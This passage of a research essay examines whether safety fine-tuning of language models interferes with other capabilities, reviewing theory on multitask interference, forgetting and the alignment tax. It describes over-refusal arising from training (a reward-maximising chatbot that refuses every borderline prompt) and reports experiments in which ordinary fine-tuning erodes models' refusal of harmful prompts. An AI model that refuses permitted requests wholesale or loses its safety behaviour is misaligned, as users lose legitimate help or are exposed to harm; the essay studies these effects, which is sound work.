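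Too little capacity can cause interference even between tasks that never contradict each other. *Understanding Inverse Scaling and Emergence in Multitask Representation Learning* (Ildiz, Zhao and Oymak, 2024) considers linear tasks that share an R-dimensional representation. Even with unlimited examples, each task's error equals its noise plus the error from missing any directions it needs that the representation leaves out. The representation with the lowest average error keeps the directions that matter most across all tasks, counting common tasks more heavily.

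Ildiz and colleagues give an example with 120 features and three families of tasks. The first family depends on 60 of the features, the second on another 30 and the third on the remaining 30, with strengths of 1, 0.9 and 0.6. If the families are equally common, a representation with 60 dimensions goes entirely to the first family and the model learns nothing about the other two, even though the second family alone would have needed only 30 dimensions. They call this task competition. With unlimited data, adding dimensions never makes any family worse, but they prove that with few examples per task, some families can get worse as the representation grows.

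Interference also depends on how the two tasks' inputs line up. Wu and colleagues took pairs of regression tasks with nearly the same true weights (a cosine similarity of 0.96) and allowed a shared capacity of only 1. The source task helped when its inputs varied most strongly in the same directions as the target's. When the directions differed, the source task harmed the target until the source had many more examples, and then began to help. This is consistent with the finding that different inputs alone do no harm, because the tasks' true weights also differed slightly, and the inputs affect which parts of the shared solution training fits most closely.

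More source data removed the harm in this case, but not necessarily all of the error. Wu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error for such pairs. As source data grows, the bound levels off at a value that depends on the angle between the two weight vectors, though the actual error could be smaller.

Li, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*, tested whether a large enough neural network avoids interference between tasks. They used a social network of YouTube users, where each task was to predict who belongs to a particular community. The tasks shared one neural network apart from their final layers. For one target community, they chose the pair of tasks with the strongest negative transfer and widened the hidden layers in steps from 32 to 2,048 units. Joint training remained worse than separate training at every width.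 A different architecture gave the same result.

This is a single pair of tasks, selected because they interfered badly. The amount of training data was also fixed, so we can't tell whether more would have helped. Still, the example illustrates a gap in the capacity argument. Wu and colleagues prove that a solution without interference exists when there is enough capacity, but training a nonlinear network on limited data may not find it. Their proof also relies on each task having its own output weights, so every example must come labeled with its task.

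### Adjusting how strongly tasks interact

Some methods do avoid negative transfer, at least in theory. In *Large Dimensional Analysis and Improvement of Multi Task Learning*, Tiomoko, Couillet and Tiomoko Ali (2020) studied a model similar to Chen and Gao's, with the same common and individual parts but squared error. They found that the usual practice of labelling the two classes +1 and −1 in every task can cause severe negative transfer.

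To fix this, Tiomoko and colleagues replace these labels with scores, chosen separately for each class and task to minimise the error on one target task. If the difference between the two classes in another task is unrelated to that in the target task, the best score for the other task's examples is zero, so its labels don't influence the target. They conclude that, with these scores, additional tasks can only help. But the best scores differ between targets, so applying the method to every task means fitting a separate classifier for each.

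Ilbert, Tiomoko and colleagues instead tune the strength of the connection in *Analysing Multi-Task Regression via Random Matrix Theory*. They divide the error on new data into a signal part, through which similar tasks help each other, and a noise part, to which they attribute negative transfer. Strengthening the common part of the weights reduces the signal part of the error but increases the noise part. As the strength increases, the total error can fall steadily, rise steadily, or fall and then rise, depending on the amount of data. For two tasks with similar inputs, they derive a formula for the best strength, which increases with the amount of data and the similarity of the tasks and decreases with the noise. They also show how to estimate the quantities in the formula from the training data.

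These results make a good case that developers can control interference. But they all depend on each task having its own weights, which lets a well-chosen setting reduce the influence of an unhelpful task, and no such setting exists when every task uses the same weights.

Giving tasks separate weights isn't enough to make interference vanish either. *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi-Task Learning* (Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou, 2026) analyses linear tasks with the same kind of pull towards the mean as in Chen and Gao's model. The number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples. With many tasks, joint training then becomes equivalent to training each task alone with two extra terms. One penalises large weights, and the other rewards weights that point in the same direction as the task's true weights. The reward is larger for more similar tasks and zero for unrelated ones, which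 get only the penalty. Neither term fades in the limit. In an example with four classification tasks, joint training did better than separate training when the tasks were similar and worse when they were dissimilar.

One reason for the different limit is that Alrashdi and colleagues average the loss over examples, whereas Chen and Gao add it up. In the two-means problem, dividing each sum by n and keeping the penalty ρ fixed changes the weight on the other task's data from ρ/(n + 2ρ) to

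ρ/(1 + 2ρ)

This no longer depends on n. With ρ = 0.1, it is 0.083 whether there are a hundred examples or a billion. Adding a fixed penalty to the average loss is equivalent to adding a penalty to the total loss that grows in proportion to n, so the penalty's relative influence doesn't shrink as n grows. Whether interaction vanishes can therefore depend on whether the fixed penalty is added to the average loss or the total loss, a choice that looks like a matter of notation.

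### Sharing within a prompt

Tasks can also share a mechanism without further training. During in-context learning, a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed. In *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, Li, Ding and Hu (2026) study prompts that contain examples of several tasks in sequence. They analyse linear regression tasks with M examples each and a simplified form of attention, the operation that lets a language model use earlier parts of its input.

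This simplified attention averages over all the examples so far, so its prediction for the current task reflects the average of all the tasks' weights. For standardised inputs and a model trained on long prompts, the noise part of the error falls like 1/M, but longer prompts don't remove the bias, which approaches the squared distance between the current task's weights and that average. With two tasks, the bias is a quarter of the squared distance between their weights, as it is for one shared weight with equal samples.

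They find the same division for forgetting, which they measure by how much the prediction for an earlier task changes after training on the later tasks. Part of the change shrinks like 1/M, and the rest stays if the tasks' average patterns differ.

They then tested a real language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with examples of judging sentiment followed by examples of classifying news by topic. With one example of each task, the earlier sentiment example lowered accuracy on news from 73.6% to 58.0%. With 19 examples of each, this interference had disappeared. But the news examples lowered accuracy on sentiment in both cases, from 93.4% to 47.2% with one example per task and from 92.2% to 53.6% with 19.

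Li, Ding and Hu interpret the remaining loss as the bias in their theory. That is plausible, but 19 examples are too few to establish a limit. The recovery on news also suggests that real attention can separate tasks better than simple averaging does. The sentiment task has only two answers, so 47.2% is worse than guessing. The model may often have answered the wrong question, which would be a failure to recognise the task rather than a compromise between two solutions.

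### Noise and forced compromise

In the theoretical results, interference vanishes with more data if it comes from estimation noise, but persists if it comes from a forced compromise. A fixed penalty matters in a small sample because the estimates are noisy, and more examples of each task remove that noise. A compromise is forced if no available setting of the weights gives every task its best result, or if the training objective keeps penalising a setting that does, however much data there is.

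We need to know more than the number of training examples to apply the rule to a particular model. In the two-means problem, a million examples of each task put the shared weight almost exactly halfway between the two correct values. Changing the proportions of the data moves the weight closer to one task's correct value and further from the other's. Both tasks can have the correct value only if there is a second weight and a way to identify which task each example belongs to.

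## Which assumptions fail when a language model is fine-tuned for safety?

None of the theorem's main assumptions fully holds when a developer fine-tunes a language model for safety. The most damaging failure is that the safety dataset has no examples of most behaviours the developer hopes to preserve, and the theorem guarantees nothing about a task without examples.

| | The theorem | Typical safety fine-tuning |
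|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Joint training against separate training | One network before and after an update |
| Functions | One for each task | One set of weights for all tasks |
| Data | Every task keeps a fixed share as the total grows | Most behaviours have no examples in the safety set |
| Order | All tasks train together | Safety training mostly comes after pretraining |
| Optimisation | Training reaches the exact minimum of a convex problem | Training stops early on a non-convex loss |
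| Sampling | Independent examples from fixed distributions | In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own examples |
| What converges | The rate of classification errors | Developers also care about confidence, tone and length |

### One function for every task

A language model has no separate function for each task, but it often doesn't need one, because the prompt usually shows which task it belongs to. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-2, write what a general model has to learn as

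p(output | input, task)

This is the probability of an output given both an input and a task. A translation example can be a single piece of text containing an instruction to translate into French, the English sentence and the French sentence. Because the instruction is part of the input, one function can translate a sentence after one instruction and summarise it after another.

This doesn't work for prompts that leave the task unclear. Suppose a training set contains 100 prompts that the model can't tell apart, all asking how much of a certain painkiller is dangerous. The safety data pair 60 of them with a refusal, and the general data pair the other 40 with an answer. Language models minimise log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response in the data. If the model refuses with probability q, its total loss on these prompts is

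−60 log q − 40 log(1 − q)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 60/q = 40/(1 − q), so q = 0.6 and the best-fitting model refuses 60% of the time. With a million times as many examples in the same proportions, both terms are a million times larger, so the solution is still 0.6.

A model trained only on the safety examples would always refuse, and one trained only on the general examples would always answer, so neither would make errors on its own task. If the joint model picks its responses at random according to their probabilities, it gets 40% of the safety examples and 60% of the general examples wrong. If it always gives its most likely response, it refuses every time and gets every general example wrong.

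A larger network would face the same problem because it would receive the same prompts. Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning* that it may be impossible to minimise every task's excess error at once, even with a very large class of models. More informative prompts would help, though. If the 40 prompts came with a note that the user is a nurse, the model could learn to answer nurses and refuse everyone else.

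The same problem arises when developers train on preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that influenced a rater's choice but isn't in the model's input. In their example, some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one, but the reward model's input doesn't include which criterion each rater used. They prove that, even with unlimited data, a standard reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against the others.

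If refusing and answering are the only options and refusal wins 60% of the comparisons, refusal gets the higher reward. A chatbot trained only to maximise that reward would refuse every time rather than 60% of the time.

Adding a third response can change which one a reward model ranks first. Suppose that 60% of raters rank a refusal first, an answer with a warning second, and a plain answer last. The other 40% rank the answer with a warning first, the plain answer second, and the refusal last. The refusal wins 60% of its comparisons with each alternative. The answer with a warning beats the refusal 40% of the time and the plain answer every time, an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks it first even though 60% of raters prefer the refusal. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not change this ranking.

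### Behaviours without examples

Because Chen and Gao's theorem bounds an average over tasks, its guarantee is weaker for rare ones. If B is the bound on the average, e_t the excess error on task t and p(t) the task's share of the data, then

p(t)e_t ≤ B

and so e_t is at most B/p(t). The published proof of the corollary about individual tasks leaves out the division by p(t). This makes no difference in the limit, because B/p(t) also goes to zero if the share is fixed and positive. With a finite amount of data it can make a large difference. A share of 0.001 multiplies the bound by 1,000, so if the average excess error is at most 0.1%, the bound for that task is 100%. An excess error can't be higher than that, so the bound tells us nothing.

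The guarantee also weakens as we divide language into more tasks. With T equally common tasks, the bound for each is T times the average bound. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) say in *RL's Razor* that it is infeasible to measure forgetting on every task a large pretrained model has already learned, because the set of those tasks is vast or even unbounded.

If a task's share of the data is zero, p(t)e_t ≤ B becomes 0 ≤ B, which is true whatever the error on that task, so the bound guarantees nothing about it. The objective also weights each task's penalties by the task's share of the data, so a task without examples adds nothing to the loss or the penalties, and every choice of f_t gives the same objective value.

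Chen and Gao describe a milder version of this problem. They write that a self-learning robot that mostly cleans houses should get better at cleaning, while its other skills may not improve and may even decline. Its average performance could still rise because cleaning makes up most of its work.

Safety fine-tuning can be a more extreme case. Suppose a company fine-tunes its chatbot on 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. Arithmetic, patience with angry customers and replies in Portuguese each have a zero share of the training data. Those shares stay at zero even with ten million harmful prompts, so step 3 of the argument, that developers have a great deal of data, doesn't help. The company can mix in general examples, but this gives a positive share only to the behaviours those examples show.

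### Comparing a model with its earlier self

The theorem compares joint with separate training, whereas a developer wants to compare a model before and after a safety update. An update can make a model worse even if joint and separate training give equal errors. For example, suppose a chatbot misreads 3% of customers' messages before an update and 5% afterwards. If a separate model trained only on the company's labelled messages also misreads 5%, joint and separate training do equally well, even though the update raised the chatbot's error rate.

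Training on tasks one after another can cause interference even if the model has enough capacity, the data contain no noise and the tasks don't conflict. For example, a model with two weights might predict w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task 1, x₂ is always zero and the correct output is x₁, so w₁ must be 1. In task 2, x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the correct output is zero, so w₁ + w₂ must be 0. Joint training reaches w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, which solve both tasks perfectly.

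Suppose we start with both weights at zero and train on task 1, which moves them to (1, 0). We then train on task 2 alone. Its two inputs are always equal, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and training ends at (0.5, −0.5). The model has learned task 2 perfectly, but its outputs on task 1 are half what they should be. More examples of task 2 wouldn't change this, because the loss on task 2 is already zero.

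Training on the earlier data again does help. Another round on task 1 gives (1, −0.5), another on task 2 gives (0.75, −0.75), and each further pair of rounds halves the remaining error on task 1. Alternating between the tasks therefore eventually leads to the joint solution. No compromise between the tasks is needed here, and interference persists only if training never returns to task 1.

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) describes the same process for overparameterised linear models, which have more weights than they need to fit their examples. Training on each new task projects the previous solution onto the new task's set of solutions, just as training on task 2 moved (1, 0) to the nearest point where the weights sum to zero. The damage depends on how much the tasks overlap. Training on task 2 would leave w₁ unchanged if the task used only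 x₂, and would change neither weight if the task were identical to task 1.

*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) finds that, in a similar two-task model, forgetting is greatest for tasks of intermediate similarity when the model is suitably overparameterised, and that overparameterisation alone can't always prevent forgetting. But Goldfarb and Hand (2025), in *Analysis of Overparameterization in Continual Learning under a Linear Model*, prove that the error on the first task stays low in their two-task setting if the ratio of weights to examples is high enough. So extra weights can protect an earlier task in some linear models but not all.

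Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, compare two ways of combining supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation, both of which developers use in practice: training on one after the other, and training on both together. Their theory assumes that the model scores possible responses using fixed features, as if a developer trained only a language model's final layer. They show that on some datasets, preference optimisation followed by supervised fine-tuning falls short of the best trade-off between the two objectives by at least a fixed amount, however long each stage lasts.

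If training instead switches at random between the two kinds of example, they prove that the shortfall falls at least as fast as a constant times

log T / √T

where T is the number of training steps. This expression is 0.092 for 10,000 steps and 0.014 for a million. The two results concern more steps on given datasets, not larger datasets, and the result for sequential training shows only that bad cases exist.

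Fernando and colleagues also tested sequential and joint training on Llama-3-8B. Another language model compared the trained model's responses with those in a preference dataset. It rated the trained model's responses better 57% to 66% of the time after sequential training, and 82% to 88% of the time after three forms of joint training. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, was about 73% after sequential training and between 72% and 76% after joint training. So the choice between sequential and joint training affected the rated quality of responses much more than it affected a standard capability score.

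The theorem also assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of its objective. The objective is convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, and the norm penalty ensures that only one solution is best. Training therefore ends at the same functions wherever it starts and keeps nothing from the starting point. In fine-tuning, however, the developer wants to preserve the starting point. Even in the convex two-weight example, every pair of weights that sums to zero solves task 2, and the starting point determines which pair training reaches. A large network's loss is also non-convex, so the result can depend on details such as the order of the examples.

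Developers usually stop fine-tuning before it reaches a minimum, which can limit forgetting because the weights move less. This is a different reason from the one in the theorem. If we stop halfway through task 2 in the example, the weights are (0.75, −0.25), and the outputs on task 1 fall by a quarter instead of a half, but task 2 is only half learned.

### Examples that the model generates

Chen and Gao's proof relies on averages over the training examples approaching the true averages, so it assumes that the examples are independent and come from fixed distributions. The paper leaves data that arrive in sequence to future work. Reinforcement learning departs further from the assumption because the model learns from responses it generates, so each update changes the distribution of later examples.

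More attempts therefore needn't produce more examples of every kind of response. If a model refuses a borderline prompt 90% of the time, 1,000 attempts include about 100 answers that training can reward. If the refusal rate rises to 99.9%, they include about one. The share of answers in the data then shrinks during training, whereas the theorem requires every task's share to stay fixed.

Yet reinforcement learning can also preserve more of what a model has learned than supervised fine-tuning does. Shenfeld and colleagues used both methods to train a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. As the model improved at a new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly the same with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning.

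Their explanation is that reinforcement learning mostly makes some of the model's existing responses more likely, while supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards responses it would rarely have given. Across both methods, forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and trained models' responses on the new task. In a small image-classification experiment, they used supervised training on the correct labels closest to the original model's outputs, and this caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

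These experiments taught new capabilities, not refusals, so they don't show how much safety training would disturb the rest of the model. When one of the theorem's assumptions fails, the theorem can't predict the result, but the experiments do show that a model can still keep its earlier abilities.

### Equal errors, different behaviour

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that error rates converge. It doesn't cover confidence, because the classifiers minimise hinge loss. The function with the lowest hinge loss gives +1 whether 60% or 99% of a certain kind of email is spam. That leads to the right decision in both cases, but it doesn't distinguish a close case from a clear one.

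Log loss keeps this information, since the best-fitting model in the painkiller example refuses with probability 0.6 and would refuse with probability 0.99 if 99% of the examples were refusals. But developers often measure only whether a response is acceptable, and many different responses can be acceptable. In an image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, a network is given a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct for a picture of a 4. One network could answer "2" for every even digit and another could answer "8", and both would be 100% accurate on those digits.

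Safety tests can also miss differences in behaviour. One chatbot might refuse with a single polite sentence and another with three paragraphs of warnings. If both refuse every harmful prompt and answer every harmless one, a test that counts refusals gives them the same score. Few studies measure more than accuracy. *CapTrack* (2026) notes that most earlier studies of forgetting in post-training covered only a small fraction of relevant capabilities and left behaviour and interaction with users largely unexplored.

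### The strongest case for the inference

A better argument for the inference than the one from kernel classifiers starts from the total log loss, which is a sum over prompts. The loss on each prompt is lowest when the model gives every response the probability with which it follows that prompt in the data. If one model can do this for all prompts at once, it minimises every term in the sum, whatever their weights. Adding harmful prompts with refusals gives those prompts more weight but doesn't change the best response probabilities for any other prompt.

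In the limit of unlimited data, then, safety training would cause no interference. The conclusion would also cover more than error rates, because the probability of a response depends on all its words and therefore on its tone and length. This argument doesn't use Chen and Gao's theorem or its separate functions. It does need several conditions, each of which a defender would have to establish:

1. The data cover every task and behaviour that the developer wants to preserve, and each keeps a positive share as the data grow.
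2. The safety examples and all the other examples train the model together until the end.
3. The prompt reveals the task wherever two tasks require different responses.
4. The model has enough capacity to respond as well as possible to every prompt at once.
5. Training comes close to the best possible solution.
6. The examples come from distributions that don't change as the model changes.

A final training stage that uses only safety data does not meet the first two conditions. Mixing in general data, or adding safety data during pretraining, comes closer to meeting them. Experiments are needed to show how well replaying earlier data works in practice.

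Radford and colleagues give some theoretical support for treating ordinary language modelling as joint training. A supervised task uses the same loss as language modelling, but only on the output part of the text, so a model that predicts all text as well as possible also predicts the outputs of those tasks as well as possible. They recognise that the remaining difficulty is reaching that optimum in practice, which is the fifth condition. All four of their models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, still underfitted their training text.

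Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2021), in *Language Modelling as a Multi-Task Problem*, tested directly for task interaction in small LSTM language models. They studied words such as "ever" and "any", which are acceptable in some contexts ("nobody has ever been there") but not in others ("somebody has ever been there"), and treated each of nine kinds of context as a task. The models needed fewer examples of rarer contexts to reach 95% of their final accuracy (the correlation between frequency and examples needed was 0.89). This suggests that the models used what they had learned elsewhere, though some of that may have been general knowledge of the language. The result supports step 2 of the argument, that a language model learns many tasks, but it also shows that those tasks affect one another during training. Weber and colleagues also note that what counts as a task for the model, and how similar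 the tasks are, can change as it learns, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed list of tasks.

Hanneke and Xu (2026), in *When More Data Doesn't Help*, prove that with enough tasks, no method that sees only the pooled datasets can always make the best use of them, however much data each task has. This is because such a method can't always tell which datasets are most useful for the target task. The result weakens the defender's case less than it may seem to, because it limits how much tasks can help one another, and the defender only needs them not to do harm.

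Capacity is harder to assess. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (Khan, 2026) treats the shared part of a model as a channel that can keep only a limited amount of information about its input. If T independent tasks each need b bits from the shared part, it has to keep at least T × b bits. A hundred unrelated tasks that need two bits each would require 200 bits, while related tasks can share some bits and require fewer. If developers keep adding unrelated tasks without increasing capacity, at least one task eventually has to lose information, and more data can't prevent it.

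Khan's analysis requires the shared part of the model to serve every task for the same input. This may be too strict for a language model, which needs to keep only what the current task uses if it can identify that task from the prompt. Limited capacity may matter more for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains small low-rank additions to them. If all the fine-tuning tasks share those additions, they also share their limited capacity.

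A larger model makes the fourth condition easier to satisfy, but it may need more data to find the solution that its capacity allows. Wegel and colleagues prove that, for classification with several objectives, the number of labelled examples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the complexity of the model class. This holds even if the learner already knows the best classifier for each task, because it still has to learn how to trade off the tasks' errors. For log loss, they show that unlabelled examples can meet much of this need.

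## Does a model's size keep safety updates away from other capabilities?

A larger size helps keep a safety update from changing a model's other capabilities, but it can't guarantee this. In a large model, the update has very little accidental overlap with capabilities unrelated to safety. At any size, though, it can overlap with capabilities that rely on the same knowledge, and an update that starts out separate can come to overlap with other capabilities during training.

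The argument from size, like Chen and Gao's theorem, is about a limit, but one in which the number of dimensions grows rather than the amount of data. In a space with many dimensions, two directions chosen at random are almost always nearly perpendicular. So if a safety update moves a model in one direction and arithmetic depends on another, the update should hardly affect arithmetic in a large enough model.

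### Random directions in a large space

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. For random directions in n dimensions, the squared cosine averages 1/n, which is a half in a plane and 0.00024 in 4,096 dimensions. A squared cosine of 0.00024 corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this fact to model harmless fine-tuning. They treat a model's n weights as the coordinates of a point, and fine-tuning as a step of length η in a random direction. Suppose that some skill is sensitive to movement in only k directions. (Springer and colleagues write d for this number, but we need d for a model's width below.) On average, the step puts

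k/n

of its squared length into those directions. With 1,000 sensitive directions among 8 billion weights, that is 1.25 parts in 10 million.

To turn length into damage, they use the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how quickly a model's output probabilities change as its weights move in each direction. They measure damage to a skill by the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models' responses to that skill's prompts. For a small step Δθ, the damage is approximately

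½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

If F is λ in each sensitive direction and zero in the others, a random step causes an average damage of ½λη² × k/n. A step of the same length entirely within the sensitive directions causes ½λη², which is 8 million times as much in this example.

Even if only a small share of an update lies in the sensitive directions, though, the movement in them may not be small. If an update changes each of a model's n weights by about s, its squared length is about ns², and the part in the k sensitive directions averages about ks², regardless of model size. For a fixed k, the movement in those directions shrinks as models grow only if the update's squared length grows more slowly than the number of weights.

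Real updates also aren't random. Springer and colleagues present the random step as a null model, a baseline to compare with evidence, and conclude that it fails. They cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data sharply reduced refusals of harmful prompts within five training steps.

They study ordinary fine-tuning that damages safety, whereas we are asking about safety fine-tuning that might damage something else. The formula for a random step works equally well in this reverse case, but applying it here is an inference. Their damage formula also assumes that the starting model is already at its best on the skill. If a model could still improve at arithmetic, a safety update could either raise or lower its performance, and for small updates the change would be proportional to the update's length, not its square.

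### Overlap that greater width removes, and overlap that stays

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, applies similar geometry to a model's internal state instead of its weights. At each layer, a language model represents what it has read as d numbers per token, where d is the model's width, often a few thousand. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space, v\*, and each capability to another. Training shifts the state, and the effect on safety or a capability is how far the state moves along the corresponding direction.

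The alignment tax rate is then

τ = ‖P_C v\*‖²

where P_C v\* is the part of v\* that lies in the space spanned by the capability directions. Since v\* has length 1, τ is between 0 and 1. For a single capability at an angle α to safety, it equals cos² α.

Young limits the length of the shift to a budget B, which stands for the KL penalty in training. If the shift changes the capability by ΔC, the largest possible safety gain is

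ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²)

The first term is the effect on safety of moving a distance ΔC along the capability direction. The rest of the budget can go on movement perpendicular to the capability, and the second term is the most safety that this movement can add. With ΔC = 0, the formula gives the safety gain available without changing the capability at all. For any number of capabilities, this free gain is

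B√(1 − τ)

Suppose cos α is −0.3, so τ is 0.09. Moving along the safety direction gains B in safety and loses 0.3B in capability. The best shift that leaves the capability unchanged gains 0.954B in safety, so a developer could avoid the capability loss by giving up less than 5% of the safety gain. Some methods are designed to do this by projecting updates away from capability directions. Ordinary safety training doesn't produce this shift unless its objective also includes the capability.

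If cos α were +0.3 instead, τ would still be 0.09, but moving along the safety direction would improve the capability by 0.3B. The tax rate therefore measures the strength of the task interaction, not whether it helps or harms. At α = 0, τ is 1 and the formula gives ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together. Young describes τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but that is true only when the two directions are opposite.

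To see how the tax changes with width, Young divides the overlap into two parts. Intrinsic overlap comes from the tasks and would remain in an infinitely wide model. Incidental overlap arises because a model packs many features into a limited number of dimensions. If the incidental directions are random, the average tax rate is approximately

τ = τ₀ + m′/d

where τ₀ is the sum of the squared intrinsic overlaps and m′ is the number of capabilities without any. The table shows the result for one capability with an intrinsic overlap of 0.3 and 50 with none.

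| Width d | Incidental part, m′/d | Total tax rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.049 | 0.139 |
| 4,096 | 0.012 | 0.102 |
| 16,384 | 0.003 | 0.093 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.090 |

At a width of 4,096, the 50 unrelated capabilities together add only 0.012, while the related one adds 0.09, which remains at any width. Young suggests chemistry as a capability with intrinsic overlap, because the same knowledge can help someone answer a legitimate question or synthesize a dangerous compound.

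*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) independently supports the incidental part. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, as well as more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions, so their directions must overlap. In a small artificial model, Liu and colleagues found that the squared overlaps shrink in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, and four families of open language models matched the artificial model's predictions. They didn't study safety directions, and we can't tell from their result how much intrinsic overlap there is.

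The incidental part also depends on how many capabilities we want to preserve. If m′ grows in proportion to the width d, m′/d doesn't shrink. For example, 4,096 independent capability directions fill a space of 4,096 dimensions, so τ is 1 and every possible shift changes at least one capability. This is a problem if we want all of the rest of the model to stay the same, because the set of tasks a language model has learned may be unbounded.

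But Young's analysis uses a single average shift for all prompts. A real update can shift the internal state a lot for harmful prompts and very little for arithmetic, so there may be more room to change safety behavior without affecting other capabilities than τ suggests.

Young also acknowledges that safety and capabilities may not correspond to straight directions, and that the formulas hold only for small shifts. The formulas apply to one layer at a time, and directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect each other later in the network. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found that intervening on one refusal direction changed how strongly the model represented a perpendicular one.

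Young compares the theory only with existing experimental results. For example, Young calculates that a LoRA update of rank 8 in 4,096 dimensions has an average squared overlap of 0.2% with a random capability direction, and compares this with a report that LoRA safety training kept capabilities within 1% of their original level. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of squared length and the second is a change in benchmark performance. Young notes that any theory in which an angle controls the trade-off would fit the existing results equally well. Properly testing the theory would require measuring each capability's tax rate across models of different widths, which Young leaves to future work.

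Young's law doesn't include sample size, so more data of the same kind wouldn't reduce m′/d. Nor would a wider model remove the sampling noise in Chen and Gao's theorem. Evidence for one of these limits is therefore not evidence for the other.

### Do wider networks forget less?

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (Graldi, Breccia et al., 2025) studies how width affects forgetting in image classifiers trained on several tasks in sequence. Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether larger networks forget less. The paper attributes this to differences in how much a network's internal features change during training.

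In lazy training, a network's features barely change, and it behaves much like a linear model with fixed features. In rich training, the features change by a similar amount at any width. Widening networks reduced forgetting when it also made training lazier, but made little difference when feature learning was held constant. Forgetting also rose sharply once feature learning passed a certain level.

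In one exception that may be relevant to language models, extra width did reduce forgetting when each task contained many classes of image. The features learned on the first task were useful for the later ones and changed little afterwards. Graldi and colleagues call this a pretraining effect because the first task plays a role similar to pretraining.

The experiments on image classifiers show that width alone isn't enough to reduce forgetting. It helps when training leaves the existing features mostly in place. Safety fine-tuning may resemble this favourable case because it starts from a heavily pretrained model, but we can't establish that from image classifiers.

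### How an update can drift into sensitive directions

Young's geometry describes small changes near the starting model. Springer and colleagues object that even an update that starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions may not stay that way. Their argument requires three conditions:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** The skill depends strongly on a small number of directions in the space of weights, and hardly at all on the others.
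2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning step is nearly perpendicular to those directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** As the weights move, the direction of training turns towards the sensitive directions.

We can see how this works with two weights, x and y, that both start at zero. Suppose that the loss on the new task is −x − xy, and that the damage to an existing skill is ½y². At the start, changing y has no effect on the new task's loss because x is zero, so training moves only x. Once x is positive, increasing y also lowers the loss, and training starts to move y as well. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about t²/2, so the damage is about

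t⁴/8

This is 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 and 0.0002 at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so a skill can seem unaffected at first and then deteriorate quickly.

Springer and colleagues prove that, under the three conditions, the weights' movement into the sensitive directions grows like t², apart from smaller terms. They conclude that damage grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training and call it "structurally inevitable". But in the proof they drop an error term from their damage formula that can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small.

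This gap can change the conclusion. Suppose the damage in the same example is ½(y − x²/2)² instead of ½y². All three conditions still hold, and y still moves. But the damage at t = 0.1 is about 160,000 times smaller, because training moves y to almost exactly the value that keeps the skill intact. Curvature can therefore move an update into sensitive directions without damaging the skill much. The conditions also don't specify how the coupling's strength depends on model size, so we can't use them to determine whether larger models are safer.

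Springer and colleagues ran experiments that test parts of this account on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. They first estimated the Fisher matrix from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated it. This supports the first condition, but the small sample weakens the evidence. With one gradient per response, the estimate can have at most 100 directions with non-zero values, even if the true number is much larger.

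They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights. Another language model rated the fine-tuned models' responses to 520 harmful prompts on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average ratings for four of the datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
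| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

Most fine-tuning in Springer and colleagues' experiments increased harmfulness. They write that all of it did, but LoRA training on summaries or maths left Llama's harmfulness rating essentially unchanged. The same 100 maths problems raised Qwen's rating by more than two points, so the effect of a harmless dataset depends heavily on the model.

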